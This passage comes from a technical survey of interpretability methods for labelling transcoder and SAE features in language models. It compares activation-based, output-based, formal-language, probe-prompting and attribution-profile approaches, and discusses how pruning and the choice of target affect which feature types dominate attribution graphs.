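Many explainers are given only the excerpts with the strongest activations, which can share a topic that the feature doesn't depend on. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest excerpts for one feature, the resulting description was about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activations led to a wider description that included "buff", "buffs" and the television show Buffy. The detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93, and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95. "Buffer" and "Buffy" share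 a string of letters, which the first description didn't mention. Spelling doesn't fully explain the feature, though, because the wider description also mentions zones and cushions.

The opposite happened with another feature. From excerpts across the whole activation range, the explainer produced a description of tokens that often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description scored 0.54 on detection, hardly better than the 0.51 typical of a random description. From the excerpts with the strongest activations, it produced a description about food, often leftovers, that scored 0.89.

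The food case matters for counting non-semantic features because a remark about prepositions and articles fits almost any English text, so an explainer can always give one when it has found no pattern. Counting every label that mentions grammar will include some of these failures and overstate the non-semantic share.

Strong and weak activations can also need different descriptions. Across more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest excerpts were better for ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but worse for identifying text that activates it weakly. Neither way of choosing excerpts is best for every feature. In the buffer and food cases, writing both descriptions and scoring them over the full range of activations would have shown which was better.

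The active token may also not be the cause of the activation. Attention can carry information from earlier words to a comma or a preposition, where a feature responds to it, and the excerpt then marks only that token. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B whose active tokens have no clear common pattern. They calculated which earlier tokens contributed most to its activation through the attention heads, then hid the rest of the text. The remaining words showed that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks as definite, with words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". Entities of any kind can have this grammatical role, so a description of the entities themselves would have missed it.

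A short excerpt can leave out what makes a feature activate. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token excerpts to work poorly for features that depend on longer contexts. Features for position in a text, like those Sun and colleagues found, are one example, because an excerpt from the middle of a document doesn't show how far it is from the start.

Output features are hard to label from excerpts of any length, because an explainer that sees only activating text has to infer from many different contexts what the model is about to write. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but they could not find a simple description of the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6.

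### Labels from the output side

The alternative is to look at the output directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, published in January 2025, proposed two ways to do this. The cheaper one, VocabProj, treats the feature's decoder vector $v_f$ as if it were the final residual stream and computes

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

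Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits, and LayerNorm is the normalization just before it. The result is one number for each token in the vocabulary. An explainer writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, without needing a corpus.

Their other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts and records the average change in each token's logit. The explainer receives the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. TokenChange includes effects that pass through later layers, whereas VocabProj includes only the direct path to the output. This difference should matter most in early layers, where features act mainly through other features, and VocabProj did perform worse there.

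Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests to compare these descriptions with ones based on activating text. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, they generated one set of texts while amplifying the feature and two more while amplifying random features. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

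Descriptions from activating text scored best on the input test and output-based descriptions on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources generally beat any one of them on both tests, with gains of 6 to 10 points over the best single method for Gemma-2-2B. The exception was the input test for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where no combination beat descriptions that another group had already selected for their input scores.

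The gains make sense because a feature's inputs and outputs often give different information about it. One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, which suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features of Gemma-2-2B whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection.

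Even among well-described features, the input and output descriptions were similar less than half the time. Whether a feature is classified as semantic or non-semantic can therefore depend on whether the label describes its inputs or its outputs. In one example, the inputs concern political events, while the outputs are units of time such as days and weeks. The input label names a topic, but the output label comes close to naming a type of next token.

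Output-based labels also have limits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that they may fail for position features, since no list of tokens can describe a distance from the start of a line. They also didn't separate the tokens a feature promotes from those it suppresses. The list of affected tokens looks much the same in either case, so a feature like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lowers the logit of "Austin" could get the wrong label. Their tests used SAEs and neurons, not transcoders. Output scores were lower for MLP features (45 to 50 points) than for residual-stream features (about 66), so scores for transcoders, which also model MLP outputs, may be close to the lower figures.

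### Labels of the form "say X"

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and attribution graphs, adopted a related approach in June 2025 to catch "say X" features, which its older labels usually missed (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). The explainer now receives three lists: the tokens with the strongest activations, the tokens the feature promotes most, and the tokens right after the strongest activations. If the last list has a pattern, the explainer writes "say" followed by the pattern.

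Lin gives examples but no scores. The old method labelled a layer-21 transcoder feature in Gemma-2-2B as a mix of locations, political words and code. The new method labelled it "cities", based on the tokens the feature promotes. The label for a layer-20 feature changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because an 8 followed every one of the feature's strongest activations.

The "say 8" label is uncertain. Lin notes that the tokens this feature promotes most are unrelated to the number 8, so the label is based on what appeared next in the corpus rather than on the feature's effect on the output. The feature might promote 8 indirectly, through a later layer, or it might represent some property of text that tends to precede an 8. Amplifying the feature would help to decide between these explanations.

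Neuronpedia applied the new method only to layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders, where output features are most common. This complicates comparisons between layers. If "say X" labels are more frequent in the late layers of these graphs, that is partly because the method for finding them was used only there. Lin also expects the short labels to miss subtle patterns over longer text, though Neuronpedia had found no clear example.

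### Stricter labels and labels from weights

A different problem is that ordinary English allows many descriptions of the same feature. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free text with a small formal language. Its name refers to regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. It has three basic parts:

| Part | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
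| Symbol | an exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | all forms of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | a category of meaning | "red", "blue" |

A description can join these parts in sequence, list alternatives, mark a part as optional or restrict a pattern to a context such as politics. For example, a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m." is described as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. A field usually indicates a semantic feature and a symbol often indicates a non-semantic one, but a symbol can be a name such as "Texas".

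These descriptions were about as accurate as free text on SAE features from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and they were more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues drew new excerpts for the same GPT-2 feature, the explainer produced an identical description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two free-text methods. This consistency helps a reader notice that several nodes in a graph may be near-duplicates. The rate is still low, though two different descriptions may mean the same thing.

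They also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a feature and one similar phrase that wouldn't. For 9 of 12 features, the experts did at least as well with the formal descriptions as with the free-text ones. One free-text description of a feature for "expected to" added that the phrase indicates anticipation. This led a participant to write a sentence that used "expected to" without expressing anticipation, thinking it wouldn't activate the feature. It activated the feature strongly, because the feature responds to the words rather than to that meaning.

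The formal language describes only what activates a feature. It cannot express "say 8", and none of its basic parts expresses a position in a line. It could make the labels of input features much less vague, but most of the problem with output features would remain.

WeightLens, one of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, needs no corpus and can also work without an explainer. It finds the vocabulary tokens that align unusually well with a transcoder feature's encoder vector, then adds candidates from the labels of earlier features that connect strongly to that feature. It runs each candidate through the model on its own and keeps only those that activate the feature. The label lists the remaining tokens and, optionally, the tokens that the feature promotes.

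This check is strict because a token must activate the feature without help from the context. WeightLens produced such labels for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the last two models, the share was highest in early layers and fell in the middle ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that language models could often use these labels to write sentences that activated the feature, and on that test the labels matched or beat those based on activating text. A list of tokens cannot express the context that some features need, and the labels did worse on a test of whether the feature fires only on text that fits the label.

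WeightLens doesn't give an objective count of token detectors, because a feature may do more than its validated token indicates. The features it can't label aren't necessarily semantic, since some depend on grammatical context. Labels based on activating text also scored poorly on the features that WeightLens couldn't label, which suggests that these features are harder to describe by any current method.

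### Labels that predict activity but not effects

Even an accurate description of when a feature fires doesn't show that the model uses the feature for what the description names. Huang, Geiger and colleagues raised this objection in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), before dictionary features were in wide use. Earlier that year, Steven Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on every token, then correlating the predictions with the real values.

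Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, from the best 0.6% of the whole set. Only 64% of the strings that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only half of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the description. A small calculation explains how such descriptions got high scores. Suppose that a neuron fires on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five at random. If 1% of excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

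$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.05$$

About 95% of the time, nothing in the test would reveal that half of the description is wrong.

They then tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. For a neuron described as responding to years, they gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2000 is", replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts to the output. This result is about single neurons and doesn't carry over directly to features, but the distinction between information a model contains and information it uses applies to both.

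Later work made such interventions part of the scoring. Paulo and colleagues generated text with and without a feature amplified, then used a language model to measure how much more probable the amplified text made the feature's description. They compared features at equal strength, because strong enough amplification makes any feature's effect easy to describe. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. This fits the idea that some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs are output features.

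The output test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues answers the objection in a similar way, but single transcoder features remain difficult. Golimblevskaia and colleagues amplified individual features and found that the effects matched the descriptions poorly for every labelling method and at every depth, though somewhat better in late layers. They attribute this to redundancy, since many features contribute to the same result, so changing one makes little difference. A low score can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that it is correct but the feature has little effect by itself.

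One way around this is to test features as a group. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) selected the cross-layer transcoder features that mattered most for a task, then had a language model describe them. On sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something, 50 features per prompt recovered about 30% of Llama 3.2 1B's preference for the right name, and 200 recovered 43%. This intervention shows that the selected features matter together, but it does not test their descriptions, which were scored only on how well they predict when a feature fires.

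The easiest remedy is to take more care with the few labels that support a conclusion. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, relabelled the 200 SAE features that differed most between sets of model responses, using excerpts that activate the feature alongside excerpts that don't. Someone studying a circuit could do the same for its main nodes. If a feature activates on a common word, the excerpts that don't activate it should also contain that word.

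### Labelling one preposition feature

Feature 91 in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B's transcoders is an example of how the methods are used together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that it fires on "on" and on certain verbs. Of the four excerpts they print, two end in "on" (for example, "shall be conducted on"), one in "identified" and one in "proposed".

These inputs suggest two labels. One is "the preposition 'on' and some verbs", which is accurate but doesn't explain what the words have in common. The other is "scientific writing", because all four excerpts come from academic prose, three of them plainly about physics or astronomy. That label would make the feature semantic, but it may only reflect where such phrases are common.

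To label the feature's output side, Golimblevskaia and colleagues let the model continue each excerpt and calculated which new tokens the feature had contributed to. After "on", these were "the basis of". After "proposed", they included "based on", which came several words later. After "identified", the feature contributed to "from", which is a looser link. The best label is therefore something like "say 'the basis of' or 'based on'". The feature is non-semantic because this label describes a set phrase rather than a topic.

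A method that checks only the next token could miss this, because the word right after "on" is the uninformative "the", and "basis" comes one token later.

The published evidence for this label comes from attribution, not from intervening on the feature, but it gives a prediction that an intervention could test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "basis" a probability of 40% after "shall be conducted on the", and that the feature adds 2 to the logit of "basis" and nothing to any other. Removing the feature would then divide the odds of "basis" by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, from 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, to 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%.

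The test is to switch the feature off in the real model and let attention and later layers change in response. If "basis" falls to about 8%, the label describes an effect the model depends on. If it falls only to 35%, other parts of the model have compensated for most of the loss, and the label describes an effect the model can largely do without.

Amplifying the feature in an unrelated sentence would test the competing labels. Three results are possible after "She put the keys on the":

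| What becomes more likely | Label it supports |
|---|---|
| "basis" in particular | say "the basis of" |
| formal or technical words in general | scientific writing |
| no consistent set of words | the preposition "on" and some verbs |

The last row is the weakest evidence, since a single transcoder feature often has little visible effect even when its label is right. If so, it would make sense to amplify this feature together with others that promote the same phrase, and to compare the result with that of amplifying the same number of random features.

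## Can a feature's role be read from its behaviour across prompts?

Researchers can run the model on several related prompts and classify a feature by where it becomes active, what activates it and which outputs it changes, instead of labelling it from a large corpus. This can identify a feature's role, such as promoting a certain next word, even when the text that activates it shares no topic.

### Probe prompts and four roles

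Birardi and Paulo call their version of this approach "probe prompting". They start from the attribution graph for one prompt, the seed, and keep the most influential features, enough to account for 95% of the total influence. A language model picks out the main concepts in the seed and writes four or five probe prompts about them. The probes are about as long as the seed, use the same prepositions and put the answer in the same place. For the seed "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the probes include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

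Birardi and Paulo then record each feature's activation at every token of every probe. The token with the highest activation in a probe is the feature's peak. They also sort tokens into content words and 87 functional words, such as "is", "the" and "of". The classification uses these measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Peak consistency | share of probes in which the peak falls on the feature's most common peak token |
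| Distinct peaks | number of different peak tokens across the probes where the feature is active |
| Functional confidence | confidence that the peak falls on a functional word, based on how often it does |
| Semantic confidence | 1 minus the share of active probes with a functional peak |
| Functional margin | 100 × (highest activation on a functional word − highest on a content word) / highest overall |
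| Sparsity | median over active probes of (peak − mean activation) / peak |

Each feature gets the role of the first rule it satisfies:

| Order | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dictionary | peak consistency of at least 0.80 and no more than one distinct peak |
| 2 | Say X | functional margin of at least 50, functional confidence of at least 0.90, and layer 7 or later |
| 3 | Relationship | sparsity below 0.45 |
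| 4 | Concept | layer 3 or earlier, or semantic confidence of at least 0.50, or functional margin below 50 |
| 5 | Review (excluded) | everything else |

There is one exception. Features that satisfy the fourth rule only because they are in layers 0 to 3 count as dictionary features.

Their example of a dictionary feature comes from layer 0 and the seed "The company that makes the iPhone was founded by". Its activation reaches 8.8 on "iPhone" in the probe "A famous product is the iPhone" and no more than 0.6 in the other four probes. If it is zero on the other five words of that probe, the mean is about 1.5 and the sparsity is (8.8 − 1.5) / 8.8, or 0.83.

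A relationship feature has a much flatter activation profile. One in layer 7 is active on every word of "The capital city of Delaware is Dover", with activations ranging from 15.6 on "of" to 51.1 on "capital". The mean is 36.0, so the sparsity is only 0.30. The feature's label, "(capital) related", comes from the content word with the highest activation.

The "Say (capital)" feature described earlier has the Say X role. In one probe it peaks at 62.9 on "the", just before "capital city", and in another at 26.3 on "is", just before "Austin". These two distinct peaks rule out the dictionary role. Both are on functional words, and the feature has no visible activation on content words, so its functional margin is 100. The activation before "Austin" also suggests that the feature promotes more than the word "capital" and may respond before any mention of a capital, by name or otherwise.

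To name a Say X feature, Birardi and Paulo look for the nearest content word within seven tokens of the peak. The direction depends on grammar, so they look forward from "is" or "the" but backward from "of". They then group features with the same role and name into a supernode.

These roles don't match the division into semantic and non-semantic features, so counting the features in each role would not give the non-semantic share of a circuit. Birardi and Paulo call the first role "Semantic-Dictionary", but a feature that peaks only on "of" also satisfies its rule. Conversely, the Say X role includes semantic features such as "Say (Austin)".

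The roles depend little on the exact thresholds. Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main thresholds up and down by 10%, and no change altered the roles of more than 1.5% of about 8,000 features. But three clustering methods that did not use the rules favoured between 8 and about 13 groups instead of four, and the dictionary role seems to combine two different populations. The layer limit is a bigger problem when comparing depths, because no feature before layer 7 can receive the Say X role. The role's absence from early layers is therefore not evidence that output features are absent there.

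### Do the groups have the expected effects?

In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Birardi and Paulo test the groups by swapping answers. On a prompt about a city in Indiana, for example, they suppressed the features for Indiana and Indianapolis, amplified those for Minnesota and Saint Paul, and checked whether the model's continuation mentioned Saint Paul. They let attention change in response.

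Each task had three groups of features to swap, such as those for the city, the state and the capital. A pair counted as a success if swapping any of the seven combinations of these groups worked at any of several strengths. One control used the best of three sets of random features from the same layers. The other used the most influential features, regardless of their labels, up to the same total influence.

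| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups had more chances to succeed than the controls. When Birardi and Paulo always swapped all three groups at a standard strength, the success rates were 31.4% for capitals, 6.7% for books, 23.5% for products and 4.4% for paintings. Random features reached at most 4.6% under the same conditions. The labelled groups' advantage is still clear for capitals and products, but small for the other two tasks.

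Another test suggests that extra attempts don't explain the whole difference. It tried to change the answer to Austin in prompts about the other 49 states. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states, and the hand-made groups from the public Dallas diagram succeeded for 38. Birardi and Paulo then shuffled the labels of the hand-made groups and tried all seven combinations again. None of the 49 swaps worked, so the labels carried useful information. The hand-made groups also used far fewer features, amplifying about 4 per attempt compared with 97 for the automatic groups.

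Features for the words in the prompt often interfered with swaps. In the book task, swapping the book and author groups worked for 66.7% of pairs, but adding the character group reduced this to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the added features represent the model's input, while the others represent the output it should produce.

The swaps select features by concept rather than by role, so they show that a group of features is related to Austin, but not that the rules correctly separate a feature for "Austin" from one for "say Austin".

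### Measuring causes and effects directly

A feature's activations don't show what caused them or how they affect the output, so *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures both. The paper applies its method to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the method could also be applied to transcoder features.

Each neuron gets an attribution profile for each prompt, made up of two lists of numbers:

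$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation and $x_i$ is the vector for input token $i$. The first list contains estimates of how much each input token contributed to the activation. The second contains estimates of how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.3, the neuron's contribution is 0.6. As in an attribution graph, the calculation holds the attention patterns fixed.

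Arora and colleagues took 128 neurons from each layer and calculated which tokens caused their strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers, so short excerpts are likely to be misleading in most layers.

Arora and colleagues group neurons whose causes and effects are both similar. For each prompt, they calculate the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists, $a$, and of their output lists, $b$. They set negative values to zero and combine the two as

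$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

then average $s$ over the prompts where both neurons appear. Suppose that two neurons both respond to "capital", with $a = 0.9$. If one raises the logits that the other lowers, $b$ is negative and $s$ is 0, so the method tends to keep them apart. If $b$ is 0.3, $s$ is 0.45, lower than the ordinary average of 0.6.

A language model then writes two descriptions of each group, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. Another model uses the descriptions to predict the numbers in the profiles, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit:

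| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: model | Outputs: expert | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.792 | 0.828 |
| "say a capital" | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.518 | 0.727 |
| "say Austin" | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The model's score was the best of 20 attempts, which gave it an advantage. Its two lowest input scores were for "say Austin" and "say a location", which fits the earlier evidence that output features are hard to describe by what activates them.

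Arora and colleagues then ran the whole procedure on a set of questions about state capitals, using 64 groups, and switched off one group at a time. On the Dallas question, the model normally gave "Austin" 96.5% probability. Without a group labelled "capital city first token", it answered "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Lindsey and colleagues found the same split between the kind of answer (a capital) and the place (Texas) in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

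Groups of features with similar labels can differ in importance. Another group, labelled "capital city initiation", also responds to the word "capital" and promotes the first words of capital names. Switching it off left "Austin" at 87.9%.

The profiles also revealed neurons that depend on the prompt's format. Every question ended with "Answer:", and the input descriptions of several groups mention only that word. One of these groups promotes the names of states, and another suppresses direct answers to geography questions. Their inputs are non-semantic, but a label based only on outputs would classify them as geography neurons.

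Even with the profiles fixed, the short labels can change. One suppressing group appears as "not[factual city answers]" in one of Arora and colleagues' lists and as "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another, so its role looks general in one list and specific to two places in the other. When they applied the method to unsafe medical advice, one group had a label about medication reminders, but after changing its activations they concluded that it seemed responsible for following instructions in general. The topic label had hidden this function, which would count as non-semantic.

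### Pruning before labelling

Both methods describe many units that hardly affect the answer. Chen and colleagues avoid most of the cost of describing such units by pruning them first. They estimate that describing and scoring every feature active on one prompt would cost about $98 for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with at most $2.35 for 100 selected features.

The selection compares a normal prompt with a corrupted version. For feature $f$ at position $t$, the score is

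$$S(f,t) = \sum_{s} \big(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\big)^{T}\, \nabla_{h_s(t)} \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in activation between the two prompts, $W_f^{(s)}$ is what the feature adds at place $s$ in the model, and the gradient measures how much such an addition changes the output. The 100 features with the largest scores, positive or negative, reproduced the model's output about as well as 4,000 randomly chosen active features.

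Chen and colleagues expected features that matter to a task to be easier to interpret than features in general. They tested this with three measures on a task involving Python documentation. Clarity measures whether sentences written from the description activate the feature, purity whether the description separates strongly activating text from weakly activating text, and responsiveness whether real text that fits the description activates the feature. All three fell when they kept more features:

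| Model | Features kept per prompt | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50 | 0.733 | 0.540 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 0.631 | 0.397 | 0.486 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50 | 0.770 | 0.644 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 0.620 | 0.515 | 0.588 |

This fits their expectation, but it compares larger selections with smaller ones, not important features with random ones. It also doesn't show that the most important features are semantic, because a detector for a single letter or word can have a very clear description.

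Non-semantic features can easily fall below the selection cutoff. Chen and colleagues found that a layer-0 feature active on "J", "Java" and "Jacob" just missed it when scored on its own. They recovered the feature with a second ranking, which also considers whether two features together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The feature interacted in this way with a layer-5 feature for given names, perhaps because an initial J helps the model recognise "Jacob" as a name.

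The other example is a layer-4 feature that fires on the "and" between two names, as in "Arthur and Ruby". It stayed in the circuit when the limit was 100 features per prompt and disappeared when the limit was 50. A circuit with few grammatical features may therefore reflect a low limit as much as the model itself.

### Telling "of" from "a capital comes next"

Suppose one feature is active on every "of" and another is active wherever a capital should come next. Probe prompting should classify the first as a dictionary feature, because it always peaks on "of", and the second as a Say X feature, because it can peak on several functional words.

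The probes often put the answer after "is", so a feature for capitals might be active only on that word. The role it is assigned would then depend on whether probes where it is inactive count. Birardi and Paulo define peak consistency as a share of probes, so those probes should lower it. But "iPhone" occurs in only one of the five probes for their iPhone feature, so that feature can pass the first rule only if probes with little or no activation are excluded. In that case, the feature for capitals could also pass and look like a detector for "is".

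The backward search from "of" can also produce a misleading name. If a Say X feature peaks on "of" in "the capital of", the nearest earlier content word is "capital", so the feature could be named "Say (capital)" even though the model has already produced that word.

The input side is easier for ADAG, since one neuron's activation would come mainly from "of" and the other's from words such as "capital". Its output evidence is narrower because it traces only the five most likely next tokens. On the Dallas question, these include "Austin", "Texas" and "Oklahoma". A neuron that promotes every place name would raise all three, while one for capitals should favour "Austin". But a neuron for Austin alone could look the same as one for capitals until other questions are included.

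Chen and colleagues' method might not label the "of" feature. If the corrupted prompt keeps the same "of" and the feature activates equally in both prompts, $\Delta a_f(t)$ is zero and so is the score. The feature for capitals can remain after pruning, but its description would still come only from the text that activates it.

All these results depend on the choice of prompts. One of Birardi and Paulo's concept features is named "Hopper" because it peaks on that word in probes about the painter Edward Hopper. But it also responds to "painting" and "painter", and the probes mention no other artist, so a general feature for painting could behave the same way. In another case, English probes and an English list of functional words failed on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French words to the list.

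Birardi and Paulo reply that a feature may have several meanings across a whole dictionary but needs only one clear role within the prompts under study. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain one circuit, but it doesn't justify using the name "Hopper" in a circuit about another artist.

Birardi and Paulo also tested whether features behave consistently when the wording changes. Across five phrasings that called for the same answer, features peaked on the same token 85% to 98% of the time and on the same type of token 93% to 99%. Labels were less stable across entities. When a feature appeared in the graphs for two entities, its labels were inconsistent in 7.3% of cases for capitals and 39.7% for books, though the researchers partly attribute the figure for books to the matching of literary names.

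Rewording a prompt while keeping its answer can't show what happens when the answer is no longer due. For this reason, Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near-miss probes, which differ from the seed in one respect that the model might confuse. An invented set for the present case could record which features are active on the last word:

| Prompt | Detector for "of" | Detector for "is" | "A capital comes next" |
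|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of" | active | silent | silent |
| "The population of Texas is" | silent | active | silent |
| "The capital of Texas is" | silent | active | active |
| "The Texas legislature meets in" | silent | silent | active |

The last prompt contains neither "capital" nor "is", so activity there would be good evidence that the feature anticipates a capital. The feature could still be specific to Austin. Replacing Texas with France in the third prompt would help distinguish these cases, because only a general feature for capitals should stay active.

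## Which kinds of feature dominate a circuit?

One kind of feature can dominate a circuit by making up most of its features, carrying most of the influence, or having the largest effect on the output when removed. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same graph. Published counts by feature type are rare, and the most detailed come from a single small model, Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that most features in a lightly pruned graph have no clear link to the meaning of the prompt, but that such features make up a smaller share of the most influential ones.

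### Count, influence and effect

Suppose a graph has ten features. Seven are structural, such as detectors for a preposition or the end of a clause, and each has an influence of 0.04. The other three are semantic, and each has an influence of 0.20. The structural features are 70% of the graph's features by count but have 32% of the total influence (0.28 of 0.88).

Pruning changes both shares because it removes the least influential features first. Leaving tokens and error nodes aside, different thresholds give these results:

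| Influence kept | Structural features left | Semantic features left | Structural share by count | Structural share by influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 3 | 70% | 32% |
| 80% | 3 | 3 | 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 1 | 3 | 25% | 6% |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The model's computation is the same in every row. A count of feature types is therefore hard to interpret without the pruning threshold.

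The effect of features is harder to express as a share because features are often redundant. Suppose three of the structural features promote city names, and any two of them are enough to make the model name a city. Removing one changes almost nothing, but removing all three changes the answer. The measured effect therefore depends on which features researchers remove together.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) compared influence with effect in Gemma-2-2B. They edited the model's weights to change one fact at a time, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and built an attribution graph before and after each edit. Then, in the unedited model, they changed the activations of selected features to suppress the old answer or produce the new one. Changing a single feature rarely moved the answer's logit much, but changing a group did.

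Across 24 edits, they compared choosing the features with the most influence on the answer with choosing those that differed most between the two graphs. Using the top 5% of features, choosing by influence lowered the old answer's logit by 41.3 relative to the average logit, and choosing by difference lowered it by 42.4. The new answer's logit rose by 5.9 when features were chosen by influence and by 10.0 when they were chosen by difference. Influence was useful for finding features that support the current answer, but less useful for finding those that could produce a different one.

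Friedman and Song tried strengths of up to eight times the original activation, with the sign reversed for suppression, and used the best setting for each group. These figures therefore don't measure what the model loses when a group is removed.

### Why the target matters

A feature's influence is always measured on some target, usually the logits of the most likely next tokens. Suppose the only candidates for the next token are Austin and Houston. A "say a city" feature adds 3 to both logits, and a feature for the capital of Texas adds 1 to Austin's only. If nothing else contributes, Austin has a logit of 4 and Houston 3, so their probabilities are 73% and 27%.

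| Target | "Say a city" | Texas capital |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's logit | 75% | 25% |
| Both logits, averaging each feature's two shares by probability | 82% | 18% |
| Austin's logit minus Houston's | 0% | 100% |

The "say a city" feature counts as non-semantic here because it sets the type of the next token. It dominates the explanation of why Austin has a high logit, but contributes nothing to the explanation of why the model prefers Austin to Houston. Attribution graphs normally use the weighted average in the middle row. "Say a city" contributes 75% of Austin's logit and all of Houston's, so its average share is 0.73 × 75% + 0.27 × 100% = 82%. This average favours features that promote every plausible answer.

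Removing the features gives a different picture again. Add a third candidate, the word "the", with a logit of 2 that neither feature affects:

| | Austin | Houston | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features active | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Without "say a city" | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| Without Texas capital | 42% | 42% | 16% |

Without the "say a city" feature, the model no longer names a city, but Austin is still about 2.7 times as likely as Houston. If the Texas-capital feature is removed instead, the model still names a city, but Austin and Houston are equally likely. The "say a city" feature has the larger effect on Austin's probability, but only the Texas-capital feature affects which city the model names.

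Some studies use a target that leaves out features of the "say a city" kind. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) concerns language models that grade text. Its target is the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. The probabilities come from a softmax over the rating tokens alone, so adding 3 to the logit of every rating leaves them unchanged. A feature that only promoted ratings in general would have no direct effect on this target, even if the model would not produce a rating without it. (The circuits in that paper consist mainly of attention heads and whole MLPs, but the same reasoning applies to features.)

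Comparing two graphs that lead to the same kind of answer has a similar result. Friedman and Song's score is zero for any feature that is equally active before and after the edit, so it would exclude a general feature for cities. In the Eiffel Tower case, the highest-ranked features that disappeared included one that promotes French tokens and fires on "Grand Palais at Paris". The highest-ranked features that appeared included one for contexts such as "in Rome, Italy" and one that promotes "Caesar" and "legion". Features for the papacy and for French port cities ranked lower.

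This list is almost entirely semantic, but it would look much the same even if "say a city" features had more influence in both graphs. A few of the top features had no clear interpretation and recurred across unrelated edits, one of them in 12 of 25. Friedman and Song suspect some of these reflect the editing method rather than the edited fact.

### How many features end up in groups

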